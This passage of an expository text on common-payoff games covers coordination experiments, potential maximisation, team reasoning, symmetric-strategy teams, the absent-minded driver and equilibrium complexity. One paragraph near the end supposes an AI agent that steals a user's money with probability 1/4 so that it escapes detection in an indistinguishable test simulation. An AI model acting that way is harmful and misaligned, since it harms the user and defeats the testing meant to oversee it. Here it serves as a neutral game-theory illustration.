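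In treatment A, choosing 7 is riskier in larger groups. Suppose that each of the others chooses either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 then earns a player $0.60 more than choosing 1 if all the others choose 7, and $0.60 less if any of them chooses 1, so it pays only if the chance that they all choose 7 is at least half. A single partner must therefore be at least 50% likely to choose 7, while 14 others choosing independently must each be at least 95% likely to do so.

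Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil also had students play the costly version in pairs. When the pairs stayed together, 90% of the students reached effort 7 within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, Crawford found no clear trend. Students with a fixed partner may have chosen high efforts partly to encourage the partner to do the same in later rounds.

Crawford explains the effect of group size with a simplified game in which people choose effort 1 or 2. Effort 1 always gives a payoff of 1, while effort 2 gives 2 if nobody in the group chooses effort 1, and 0 otherwise. If people meet in random pairs, effort 2 does better on average as long as fewer than half of the population choose effort 1. If the whole population plays together, a single person choosing effort 1 makes it the better choice for everyone. In either case, people who learn from past payoffs will tend to copy the choice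 that did better. In a true common-payoff game, everyone in the group gets the same payoff, so comparing payoffs within the group gives no reason to copy anyone.

Other experimenters found the same collapse in the costly game with groups as small as six. But Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, reviewed the later experiments and concluded that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Players did better when the best equilibrium paid more, when they had more rounds to experiment, or when effort cost less. Goeree and Holt, for example, found that groups of two and three reached the best equilibrium more often when effort costs were lower.

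Communication can also help players reach the better equilibrium. In a two-player game that Russell Cooper and colleagues studied in 1992, the safe action always yielded 800, while the risky one yielded 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. Devetag and Ortmann report that coordination failure was widespread without communication, remained significant when one player could send a message, and disappeared when both could.

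When Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil based payoffs on a group's *median* effort instead of its lowest, groups of nine settled at the equilibrium that matched their first-round median. Their starting point affected where they ended up, much as it does for players who follow improvement steps. Players lost money by straying from the median, and the efficient equilibrium was for everyone to choose 7.

### Expecting the highest potential

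The costly-effort game has an exact potential, equal to 0.20 times the lowest effort minus 0.10 times the sum of all efforts. If all n players choose effort e, the potential is (0.20 − 0.10n) × e. We can predict what people will do by assuming they reach the profile with the highest potential.

| Game | Potential if all choose e | Highest at | What the students did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **15 players, costly effort** | −1.3e | effort 1 | mostly fell to 1 |
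| **15 players, free effort** | 0.2e | effort 7 | mostly chose 7 |
| **2 players, costly effort** | 0 | any effort, if both choose it | no trend with changing partners, mostly 7 with fixed ones |

Monderer and Shapley noticed that the rule predicted the large-group results, but they didn't explain why and said this might be a coincidence. The rule is correct for both large-group treatments and fits the lack of a trend when partners changed, but these are few cases from one family of games.

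In a common-payoff game U is itself a potential, so the rule always picks an optimum. But its success in treatment A doesn't show that people tend to reach good outcomes, because the rule predicted the *worst* of the seven equilibria there. Milchtaich gives a two-player example of the same problem:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 0, −3 |
| **Bottom** | −3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players prefer (Bottom, Right), but the rule picks (Top, Left) because the potential is 3 there, 1 at (Bottom, Right) and 0 elsewhere. A common-payoff game with these values as its payoffs has the same potential, and there the rule picks the profile both players like best.

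Milchtaich also begins his account of static stability with that common-payoff game. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, who proposed a demanding notion of stability in 1986, said they had nothing to say about the difference between its two pure equilibria. They thought that difference belonged to the theory of bargaining before the game. Milchtaich distinguishes the two equilibria by adding up the movers' gains along a series of moves, as in the first section. He compares these incentives to forces, so that moving away from a globally stable profile takes work, like pushing an object uphill.

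This describes the difference between the equilibria, but it doesn't give players a new reason to expect the better one. In a game with an exact potential, the movers' gains add up to the change in the potential, so a profile is globally stable exactly when it is the only one that maximises the potential. If there are two optima, as when two drivers can both swerve left or both swerve right, neither is globally stable. And although the gains add up, the player who moves first still loses out unless the other follows. If players can use mixed strategies and we look only at small changes, the equilibria that pass Milchtaich's test are exactly the strict ones, including (Low, Low).

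### Slight doubts about payoffs

Players are rarely certain of one another's payoffs. In 1997 Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris called an equilibrium *robust* if, whenever the payoffs are very likely to be those of the original game, the players still have an equilibrium in which they almost always behave as they did in the original one.

(Low, Low) fails this test. Suppose a random number k takes each value 0, 1, 2, … with probability 0.01 × 0.99ᵏ. If k is 0, Row gets an extra 20 for choosing High, and so chooses High whatever Column does. The other 99% of the time, the payoffs are those of the High/Low game. Row learns only which of the sets {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, … contains k, and Column learns only which of {0, 1}, {2, 3}, … contains it.

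If Column learns that k is 0 or 1, the probability of 0 is just over a half. Row certainly chooses High when k is 0, and Column needs only a 1/3 chance of Row choosing High to prefer High too. If Row learns that k is 1 or 2, the probability of 1 is again just over a half, and Column chooses High at 1, so Row does too. The same reasoning applies to Column at 2 or 3, then to Row at 3 or 4, and so on for every later pair. In the only equilibrium, both players always choose High, although the payoffs have almost certainly not changed.

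If we instead give Row the extra 20 for choosing *Low* when k is 0, the doubt doesn't have to spread. When Column learns that k is 0 or 1, the chance that Row will choose *Low* is just over a half, but Column would need a chance of 2/3 to prefer *Low*. So there is an equilibrium in which both players always choose *High*, except that Row chooses *Low* when k is 0.

Takashi Ui proved in 2001 that in a finite game with an exact potential, a unique maximiser of the potential is robust to any slight uncertainty about payoffs, provided that any player with unusual payoffs has an action that is best whatever the others do. Morris and Ui extended the theory in 2005 to weaker kinds of potential and to sets of equilibria, which matters when there is more than one optimum.

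Failing the test is weak evidence against (Low, Low), though, because one damaging kind of doubt is enough to fail it. With the extra 20 for Low, both players always choosing Low is also an equilibrium. The argument for High also relies on a chain of reasoning that gets longer as k rises. If k is 100, the players must follow about 100 steps, and each must trust the other to have followed the earlier ones. Because the theorem is about the potential, it selects (Top, Left) in Milchtaich's example, although both players would be better off at another outcome.

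### Adjustment with noise

Occasional random moves let players leave an equilibrium such as (Low, Low). With the right kind of randomness, they spend most of their time at the optimum, even though each player reacts only to the current situation.

Suppose that n players with k actions each play many practice rounds before the one that counts. The first profile is random. In each later round, one randomly chosen player may change actions, and the others repeat their last ones. The chosen player considers only the last payoff, U(s). With probability exp(α(U_min − U(s))), where U_min is the lowest payoff in the game, the player picks an action at random from all k, and otherwise repeats the old one. The positive number α determines how reluctant players are to give up a good payoff.

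If s and s′ differ in one player's action, the probability of moving from s to s′ in one round is

T(s → s′) = exp(α(U_min − U(s))) / (nk).

Now suppose that the probability of being at each profile s is

p(s) = exp(αU(s)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(αU) over all profiles, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying the two gives

p(s) × T(s → s′) = exp(αU_min) / (nkZ).

U(s) has cancelled out, so a move from s′ to s has the same probability. This property is called *detailed balance*. Because it holds for every pair of profiles, the probabilities p stay the same from one round to the next. The players can reach any profile from any other and can stay where they are, so the probabilities approach p wherever the players start.

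In 1993 Lawrence Blume studied *log-linear* dynamics, which lead to the same long-run probabilities. The chosen player picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(α × the payoff it would give). The probability of moving from s to s′ is exp(αU(s′)) divided by n times the sum of exp(αU) over the player's actions, with the other players' actions fixed. That sum is the same for the move back, so p(s) times the probability of moving from s to s′ again equals p(s′) times the probability of moving back. Players who follow Blume's rule need to know the payoff each action would give, while in the practice rounds they need to know only the payoff they last received.

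In the High/Low game with α = 1, the weights are exp(10) ≈ 22,026 for (High, High), exp(5) ≈ 148 for (Low, Low), and exp(0) = 1 for each of the two mismatched profiles. In the long run, the players are at (High, High) 99.3% of the time, at (Low, Low) 0.7% of the time, and at a mismatch 0.009% of the time. Their average payoff is about 9.97.

By choosing a large enough α, we can bring the long-run average as close to the optimum as we like in any finite common-payoff game. Let u* be the highest payoff and u′ the second highest. Each suboptimal profile is at most exp(−α(u* − u′)) times as likely as an optimal one, and there are fewer than kⁿ of them. The average therefore falls short of u* by at most

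(u* − U_min) × kⁿ × exp(−α(u* − u′)),

which shrinks to zero as α grows.

This can take a long time, because raising α makes the players more reluctant to leave a mediocre profile as well as a good one. In the practice rounds, players at (Low, Low) leave with probability exp(−5α)/2 per round, and are then equally likely to move on to (High, High) or to return.

| α | Long-run share of time at (High, High) | Average rounds to get there from (Low, Low) |
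|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 91.3% | 53 |
| **1** | 99.3% | 598 |
| **2** | 99.995% | about 88,000 |
| **3** | 99.99997% | about 13 million |

The process can be far slower in larger games. Suppose there are 100 players with two actions each, and the highest, second-highest and lowest payoffs are 10, 5 and 0. The formula above gives an α of about 15 to guarantee an average within 0.01 of the optimum. At that α, players at a profile worth 5 would leave it less than once in 10³³ rounds. A smaller α may be enough in a particular game, but no setting could make the process fast in every game unless NP-hard problems have fast randomised solutions, because the process could then quickly find a cut of maximum weight, which is an NP-hard problem.

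The result also depends on the shared payoff. In a game with an exact potential P, the long-run probability of each joint choice under Blume's rule is proportional to exp(αP), regardless of welfare. In Monderer and Shapley's prisoner's dilemma with α = 1, the players spend 57% of the time at mutual defection and 1% at mutual cooperation.

### Asking what "we" should do

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach traced the High/Low puzzle to the question that each player asks. "What should I do, given what I expect the other to do?" has two consistent answers, High and Low, whereas "What should we do?" has only one, which is that both should choose High. A player who uses *team reasoning* works out which profile is best for the group, which requires no prediction about the other player, and then does their own part in it.

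Bacharach thought it was obvious that nearly everyone chooses High and that they are right to. Standard theory fails to explain this, and he took that as a reason to think that people reason as members of a team.

A player may still wonder whether the other is reasoning as a team. Suppose each player is a team reasoner with probability w, and that anyone else chooses Low. If team reasoners choose High, the expected payoff is 10w² + 5(1 − w)², which is more than the 5 from everyone choosing Low only if w is above 2/3. Below that, the team's best plan is Low. If players who aren't team reasoners toss a coin instead, High is the better plan for any w above zero. In Bacharach's theory, team reasoners allow for such doubts by choosing the best plan given how likely others are to take part. Whether someone thinks as "I" or "we" is a matter of psychology in this theory, so it doesn't show that a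 rational individual must think as "we". Sugden puts more weight on assurance, meaning that members need reason to believe that the others will reason as a team too.

Team reasoners also need to single out the profile they are aiming for. Suppose two players choose among four options and are paid only if they match. Three options pay 10 each, and the players have no way to agree on one of them because nothing distinguishes them from one another. The fourth pays 9. If each player picks one of the 10s at random, they match a third of the time and get 3.33 on average. They do better if both choose the 9, even though matching on a 10 would pay more.

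In 2010, Nicholas Bardsley, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Sugden used such games to compare team reasoning with a rival account, in which people assume that others pick without much thought and choose the best reply to the picks they expect. One of their two experiments strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported the rival. They concluded that how people reason depends on the context.

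The philosopher Donald Regan reached a similar idea from ethics in his 1980 book *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*. His main example is a High/Low game in which two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. The result is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. According to act utilitarianism, each person should do whatever has the best consequences in the circumstances, including what the other person does. If neither pushes, both have done as act utilitarianism requires, yet the result is 6 instead of 10.

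Regan wanted a moral theory whose followers, however many there are, always produce the best result they can together, given what everyone else does. He called such a theory *adaptable*, and proved that no theory can be adaptable if following it depends only on which action a person takes. The High/Low game shows why. Suppose Column chooses Low. Row can't follow an adaptable theory by choosing High, because the result would be 0, which is not the best possible whether or not Column is also a follower. So Row must follow it by choosing Low. By the same argument, Column follows it by choosing Low when Row does. If both choose Low, both are therefore following the theory, but they each get 5 when they could have had 10, so the theory is not adaptable.

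Regan's alternative, *cooperative utilitarianism*, therefore also concerns how people decide. Each person should be willing to cooperate, find out who else is, work out the best plan for that group given what people outside it will do, and carry out their part. Two people who do this will choose High. If Row is willing to cooperate but knows that Column will choose Low regardless, Row should choose Low too. But finding out who is willing to cooperate may require communication, and in a High/Low game played once without communication, each player must decide without any sign of what the other intends.

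## Teams whose members must use the same strategy

Some teams can't give their members different strategies. Delivery robots may all run the same program, and strangers who can't communicate have no way to decide who does what. Such a team has to choose among *symmetric* profiles, in which everyone uses the same strategy. The basic proof that the best profile is an equilibrium doesn't cover this case, because the best symmetric profile is compared only with other symmetric profiles, and a deviation by one member leads to a profile that isn't symmetric. For example, if the two self-driving taxis from the earlier example must both go to the same group of passengers, their shared payoff is 1, and either could raise it to 2 by going elsewhere.

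But two taxis with the same strategy can still do different things if the strategy is random. Suppose one group wants to go home and the other to work, and each taxi independently serves the work group with probability p. They split up with probability 2p(1 − p), so the expected payoff is

1 + 2p(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 1/2, where it is 1.5. Now a lone deviation doesn't help. If one taxi tosses a fair coin, the other has an even chance of splitting up from it wherever it goes, so the payoff stays at 1.5. The best symmetric profile is therefore an equilibrium, although the taxis would get 2 if one always went home and the other always went to work.

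### Why a symmetric optimum is an equilibrium

Emmons and colleagues proved that every *local symmetric optimum* of a finite common-payoff game is a Nash equilibrium. A symmetry of a game is a way of rearranging the players that leaves the payoffs unchanged, and players who can take each other's places must use the same strategy. A strategy profile that meets this requirement is a local symmetric optimum if no other such profile with slightly different probabilities has a higher payoff. The theorem implies that no player can gain from changing strategy alone, even by a large amount, although the definition considers only small changes that the players make together.

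To see why, suppose that k interchangeable players use the same strategy and that one of them could raise the payoff by g by switching to some action. Instead of having one player switch for certain, let each of the k players switch with a small probability ε and otherwise play as before. There are three cases:

- If nobody switches, the expected payoff is the same as before.
- If exactly one player switches, the expected payoff rises by g, whoever it is, because the players are interchangeable. The probability of this is kε(1 − ε)^(k − 1).
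- If two or more switch, the payoff may fall, but by no more than some fixed amount L. The probability of this is at most k(k − 1)ε²/2.

The new profile is still symmetric, and it raises the expected payoff by at least

kε(1 − ε)^(k − 1) × g − k(k − 1)ε² × L/2.

The gain is roughly proportional to ε and the loss to ε², so the gain is larger if ε is small enough. The original profile was therefore not a local symmetric optimum. For example, suppose there are ten players, and the team gains 0.01 if one player switches alone but could lose 100 if several switch at once. If each player switches with probability one in a million, the expected gain is more than 20 times the largest possible expected loss.

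The proof works only if players can move a little probability onto a single action. Emmons and colleagues note that this isn't always possible when actions are continuous. A player who must draw an action from a bell curve, for instance, can only move or stretch the whole curve.

Members with the same strategy can also act differently because they know different things. In one of the paper's examples, two robots need a resource that only one can use. Each knows only its own need, which is equally likely to be high, making the resource worth 6, or low, making it worth 4. The team's payoff is the resource's value to the robot that gets it. If both robots are cautious, one of them gets the resource at random. If only one is aggressive, that robot gets it. If both are aggressive, they destroy it.

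The best shared rule is to be cautious when need is low and aggressive with probability p = 1/6 when need is high. The expected payoff is 5 + p/2 − 3p²/2, which is about 5.04 at this value of p. The paper gives 4.28, but its sum undervalues some cases in which both robots are cautious. The team could get 5.25 if only the first robot were ever aggressive, but the two robots would then need different rules.

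How much a team loses by acting alike depends on which members must do so. In another example, four robot butlers stand at the corners of a square, each holding either food or drink. The guests at each corner can reach their own robot and the two next to it. Each corner adds 2 to the payoff if its guests can get both food and drink, 1 if they can get only drink, and 0 if they can't get drink. If all four robots must use the same strategy, their best strategy is to hold drink with probability 2 − √2, or about 0.59, for a total of about 6.6. If only opposite robots must match, one pair can hold food and the other drink, for a total of 8. Both profiles are equilibria.

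The converse of the theorem fails. Suppose each group of passengers is so large that it needs both taxis, so the payoff is 1 if the taxis go to the same group and 0 if they split up. Tossing fair coins is still an equilibrium, but its expected payoff of 0.5 is the lowest of any symmetric profile.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) extends the two-player result to cases in which both players might deviate together. If a player believes that the other will make the same change of strategy with probability b, the best symmetric strategy is still a best choice, whatever b is. A change that the other player doesn't copy can't raise the payoff, because the original profile is an equilibrium. If the other player does copy it, the new profile is symmetric and so no better than the original. The expected payoff from deviating is a weighted average of the payoffs in these two cases, so it can't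 exceed the original payoff.

### When two members change together

Two taxis that each toss a fair coin have an expected payoff of 1.5. If one instead goes to work with probability 1/2 + d and the other with probability 1/2 − d, the expected payoff rises to 1.5 + 2d². A small joint change can therefore improve on the coin-tossing profile, although no change by one taxi alone can. The same is true of the profile (0, 0) in the earlier game with payoff 3xy − x² − y².

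Emmons and colleagues proved that in what they call non-degenerate games, a local symmetric optimum withstands all small joint changes if and only if it is pure. A pure equilibrium is non-degenerate if at most one player could switch actions without lowering the payoff. Any joint deviation by two or more players then includes someone whose switch alone would lower it. If they all switch with small probabilities, this loss outweighs any gain from switching together, for the same reason as in the proof above.

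A mixed equilibrium is non-degenerate if the payoff isn't the same for every combination of the actions that players sometimes use. Each player is indifferent between those actions as long as the others keep mixing. But if some of the others play particular actions more often, which doesn't lower the payoff, at least one remaining player strictly prefers some actions to others and can raise the payoff by playing those more often too.

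A pure symmetric optimum can be stable in this sense even if a better asymmetric profile exists. Suppose ten robots each choose a, b or c. They get 1 if all choose a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and 0 otherwise. A shared strategy achieves the better result at most 39% of the time, when each robot chooses b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise. The best shared strategy is therefore to choose a, and no small joint change improves on it.

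The condition about degeneracy is necessary. Suppose two players each get 1 whenever at least one of them chooses a, slightly more than 1 if one chooses b and the other c, and −10 if both choose b or both choose c. The best symmetric profile is for both to choose a, which is pure. But either player can switch from a without lowering the payoff, and if one shifts some probability from a to b and the other from a to c, the expected payoff rises.

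Leaving an unstable optimum can be good for the team. If one taxi starts to favour work, the other should go home, and their payoff may rise to 2. But the payoff can fall if both react at the same time. Suppose each taxi also gets a tiny bonus for a trip home. When both are tossing coins, the bonus is enough to make each prefer home, and if both switch, the payoff falls from 1.5 to about 1.

### How often symmetric optima are unstable

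To see how common mixed optima are, Emmons and colleagues used GAMUT, a collection of programs that generate games. In its random games, each payoff is drawn uniformly between −100 and 100, and rearranging the players doesn't change the payoff. In its coordination games, the payoff is between 0 and 100 if everyone chooses the same action, and between −100 and 0 otherwise. A third family, in which the payoff is always 100 when everyone chooses the same action, gave almost the same results as the coordination games.

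They generated 100 games of each kind for every combination of two to five players and two to five actions. Finding the best symmetric profile is NP-hard, so they ran 20 searches on each game and kept the best result. Half of the searches used a standard local optimisation method, and the rest used the replicator dynamic, a model of evolution in which actions that do better than average become more common.

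The best profile found was mixed, and therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of the random games, depending on their size, but never in the coordination games. We can check the smallest case by hand. With two players and two actions, a symmetric random game has three payoffs, one for each action both players can choose and one for choosing different actions. The symmetric optimum is mixed if the payoff for choosing different actions is the largest of the three, which has probability 1/3, close to the 36% found in the experiment.

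The researchers also tested how much damage a tiny disturbance could do in the unstable games. They changed each player's payoffs by an infinitesimal amount, chosen to cause the most harm, and then had all the players switch to their best replies at once, without waiting to see what the others did. In this worst case, the common payoff fell by an average of 56% to 90%, depending on the size of the game.

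Single searches often stopped at a local optimum that wasn't the best. They found the best known profile up to 93% of the time in the smallest random games, but as little as 24% of the time in the largest coordination games, where a search can get stuck at any profile in which all players choose the same action, such as (Low, Low). Taking the best of ten searches raised the success rate to at least 87%.

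These stopping points matter for training AI agents that share one policy. A local symmetric optimum is an equilibrium, so if training reaches one, retraining a single agent can't raise the common payoff, and raising it requires changing at least two agents.

### The absent-minded driver

A person who forgets earlier decisions is much like a team whose members must use the same strategy. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who must take the second exit from a highway to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. Because the exits look the same and the driver can't remember whether one has already been passed, the driver must use the same strategy at both.

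If the driver continues with probability c at each exit, the expected payoff is 4c(1 − c) + c², or 4c − 3c². This is highest at c = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

Itzhak Gilboa turned the problem into a game between two agents, one for each exit, who don't know which of them acts first. Both orders are equally likely, so the expected common payoffs are:

| | Agent B: Continue | Agent B: Exit |
|---|---|---|
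| **Agent A: Continue** | 1 | 2 |
| **Agent A: Exit** | 2 | 0 |

If both agents continue with probability c, the expected payoff is again 4c − 3c², so the driver's best plan is the symmetric optimum of this game. This plan is an equilibrium because if B continues with probability 2/3, A gets 4/3 from either action. As Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) point out in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, the game also has an equilibrium worth 2 that the driver can't achieve. In that equilibrium, one agent exits and the other continues, so the driver gets home half the time and takes the first exit the other half.

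Without randomisation, the driver's best plan is always to continue, which is worth 1. But a driver who follows this plan and reaches an exit thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting is worth (0 + 4)/2 = 2. This looks paradoxical because the driver wants to change the plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. The taxis had the same problem when both had to choose the same action without randomising.

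With c = 2/3, the conflict disappears if the driver reconsiders only the current exit. The driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so the current exit is the first with probability 3/5. Exiting has an expected value of 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth an average of 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, so its expected value is also 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, and the driver gains nothing by changing the choice at the current exit alone. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the best advance plan has this property in any finite decision problem with imperfect memory.

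Emmons and colleagues note that their proof resembles one that Jessica Taylor published in 2016. Taylor considered an agent that chooses its actions based only on what it currently observes, with no memory. She showed that if the agent follows the best policy it could adopt in advance, then after any observation, every action the policy might choose has the highest expected payoff. This holds if the agent weights each situation it might be in by how often the policy leads there, and assumes that it will follow the policy at all other times. Like theirs, her proof shifts a little probability from one action to another and adds up the effects of changing the action on one occasion at a time.

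The converse fails, since a plan can be stable without being the best, as a variant of the driver's problem shows. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0, and driving past both 2. The best plan is always to continue. But a driver who plans always to exit knows that any exit they reach is the first. Continuing just this once would lead them to take the second exit and get 0 instead of 1. A small change at both exits wouldn't help either. If the driver continues with probability c at each exit, the expected payoff is 1 − c + 2c², which falls until c reaches 1/4 and only returns to 1 at c = 1/2. Always exiting is therefore an equilibrium like (Low, Low), except that the two players are the same driver at different exits.

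People disagree about whether a driver who considers changing the plan should assume that the change applies only at the current exit. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that the driver at one exit can determine only what happens there, and that there is no paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that this is only one reasonable assumption, since a driver who changes the plan now might expect to do the same at an identical exit later. If a change also applies to any later exit, but not to one already passed, the only plan that the driver never wants to change is to exit with probability 5/9. Judged in advance, that plan is worth about 1.19, compared with 1.33 for the best one.

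It is natural to assume that one member of a team of separate people can change strategy while the others keep theirs. This assumption is less obvious for copies of the same software. In *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) see no sharp distinction between being absent-minded, being one of several copies, and being on a symmetric team that must act alike.

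One example is an AI agent that handles a user's money. The agent gets 1 if it invests the money and 3 if it steals it. The user first runs the agent in a simulation that the agent can't tell from reality. If the agent steals in the simulation, the user withholds the real money and the agent gets 0. If the agent steals with probability p each time, its expected payoff is (1 − p)² + 3p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 9/8 at p = 1/4. A team of two agents, randomly assigned to the simulation and the real task, could get an expected payoff of 3/2 if one always invested and the other always stole.

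### How hard it is to find a symmetric equilibrium

An equilibrium can be much harder to find when the players must use the same strategy. Even with two players, picking the best cell of the payoff table no longer works if the players choose different actions in that cell, as they usually do.

Let a_ij be the common payoff when one player chooses action i and the other chooses j, and let x_i be the probability with which each player chooses i. The expected payoff is then

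Σ_i Σ_j a_ij × x_i × x_j.

Because both players use the same probabilities, the expected payoff can contain squares such as x_1², which don't appear when players choose their probabilities separately. The symmetric equilibria are the KKT points of this payoff function, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1.

*The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* (Ghosh and Hollender, 2024) proves that finding a symmetric equilibrium in these games is CLS-complete, or as hard as finding a KKT point of a smooth function in general. It extends Fearnley and colleagues' result for quadratic polynomials on a box to the case where the variables are probabilities that add up to 1. The paper's hardness result applies to exact equilibria and extremely small tolerances. With a moderate tolerance, gradient methods find an approximate symmetric equilibrium in polynomial time. Without common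 payoffs, finding a symmetric equilibrium of a symmetric two-player game is PPAD-complete, which is probably harder.

Tewolde and colleagues independently proved a similar result. Their hardness proof needs five players instead of two, but they show that the problem stays in CLS with any number of players, even when symmetries exchange actions as well as players. Their proof implies that a local optimum among profiles that respect such symmetries is an equilibrium, which Emmons and colleagues had conjectured.

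Symmetries between actions matter when players can't tell the actions apart, as in the earlier matching game with three options worth 10 and one worth 9. In a similar game from Tewolde and colleagues, matching on yellow, blue or green pays 12, and matching on red pays 10. A profile that respects the symmetry must give the three better colours equal probabilities. With probability r for red, the expected payoff is

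10r² + 4(1 − r)²,

so the best choice is always red, for 10. Avoiding red altogether is also an equilibrium, but it pays only 4.

If the players meet repeatedly, they can do better even with a shared strategy. In the first round, each picks one of the three better colours at random. Until they match, each tosses a coin to decide whether to repeat their own last colour or switch to the other player's, which gives them an even chance of matching in the next round. Once they match, they keep that colour. Their long-run average payoff is 12, because they can use their shared history to tell the colours apart.

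In the one-round game, symmetry reduces four probabilities to a single unknown, r. More generally, Tewolde and colleagues show that finding an equilibrium that respects given symmetries takes polynomial time if the symmetries sort all the actions into a fixed number of groups of interchangeable actions. One or two symmetries usually leave too many groups for this result to help.

Finding an equilibrium can remain hard even when the players aren't required to act alike. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) adds an opponent to Ghosh and Hollender's two-player game so that the teammates have to play alike in equilibrium. Finding any equilibrium of a game between a team of two and a single adversary is therefore CLS-complete. With one player on each side, the game would be an ordinary two-player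 zero-sum game, which we can solve in polynomial time.
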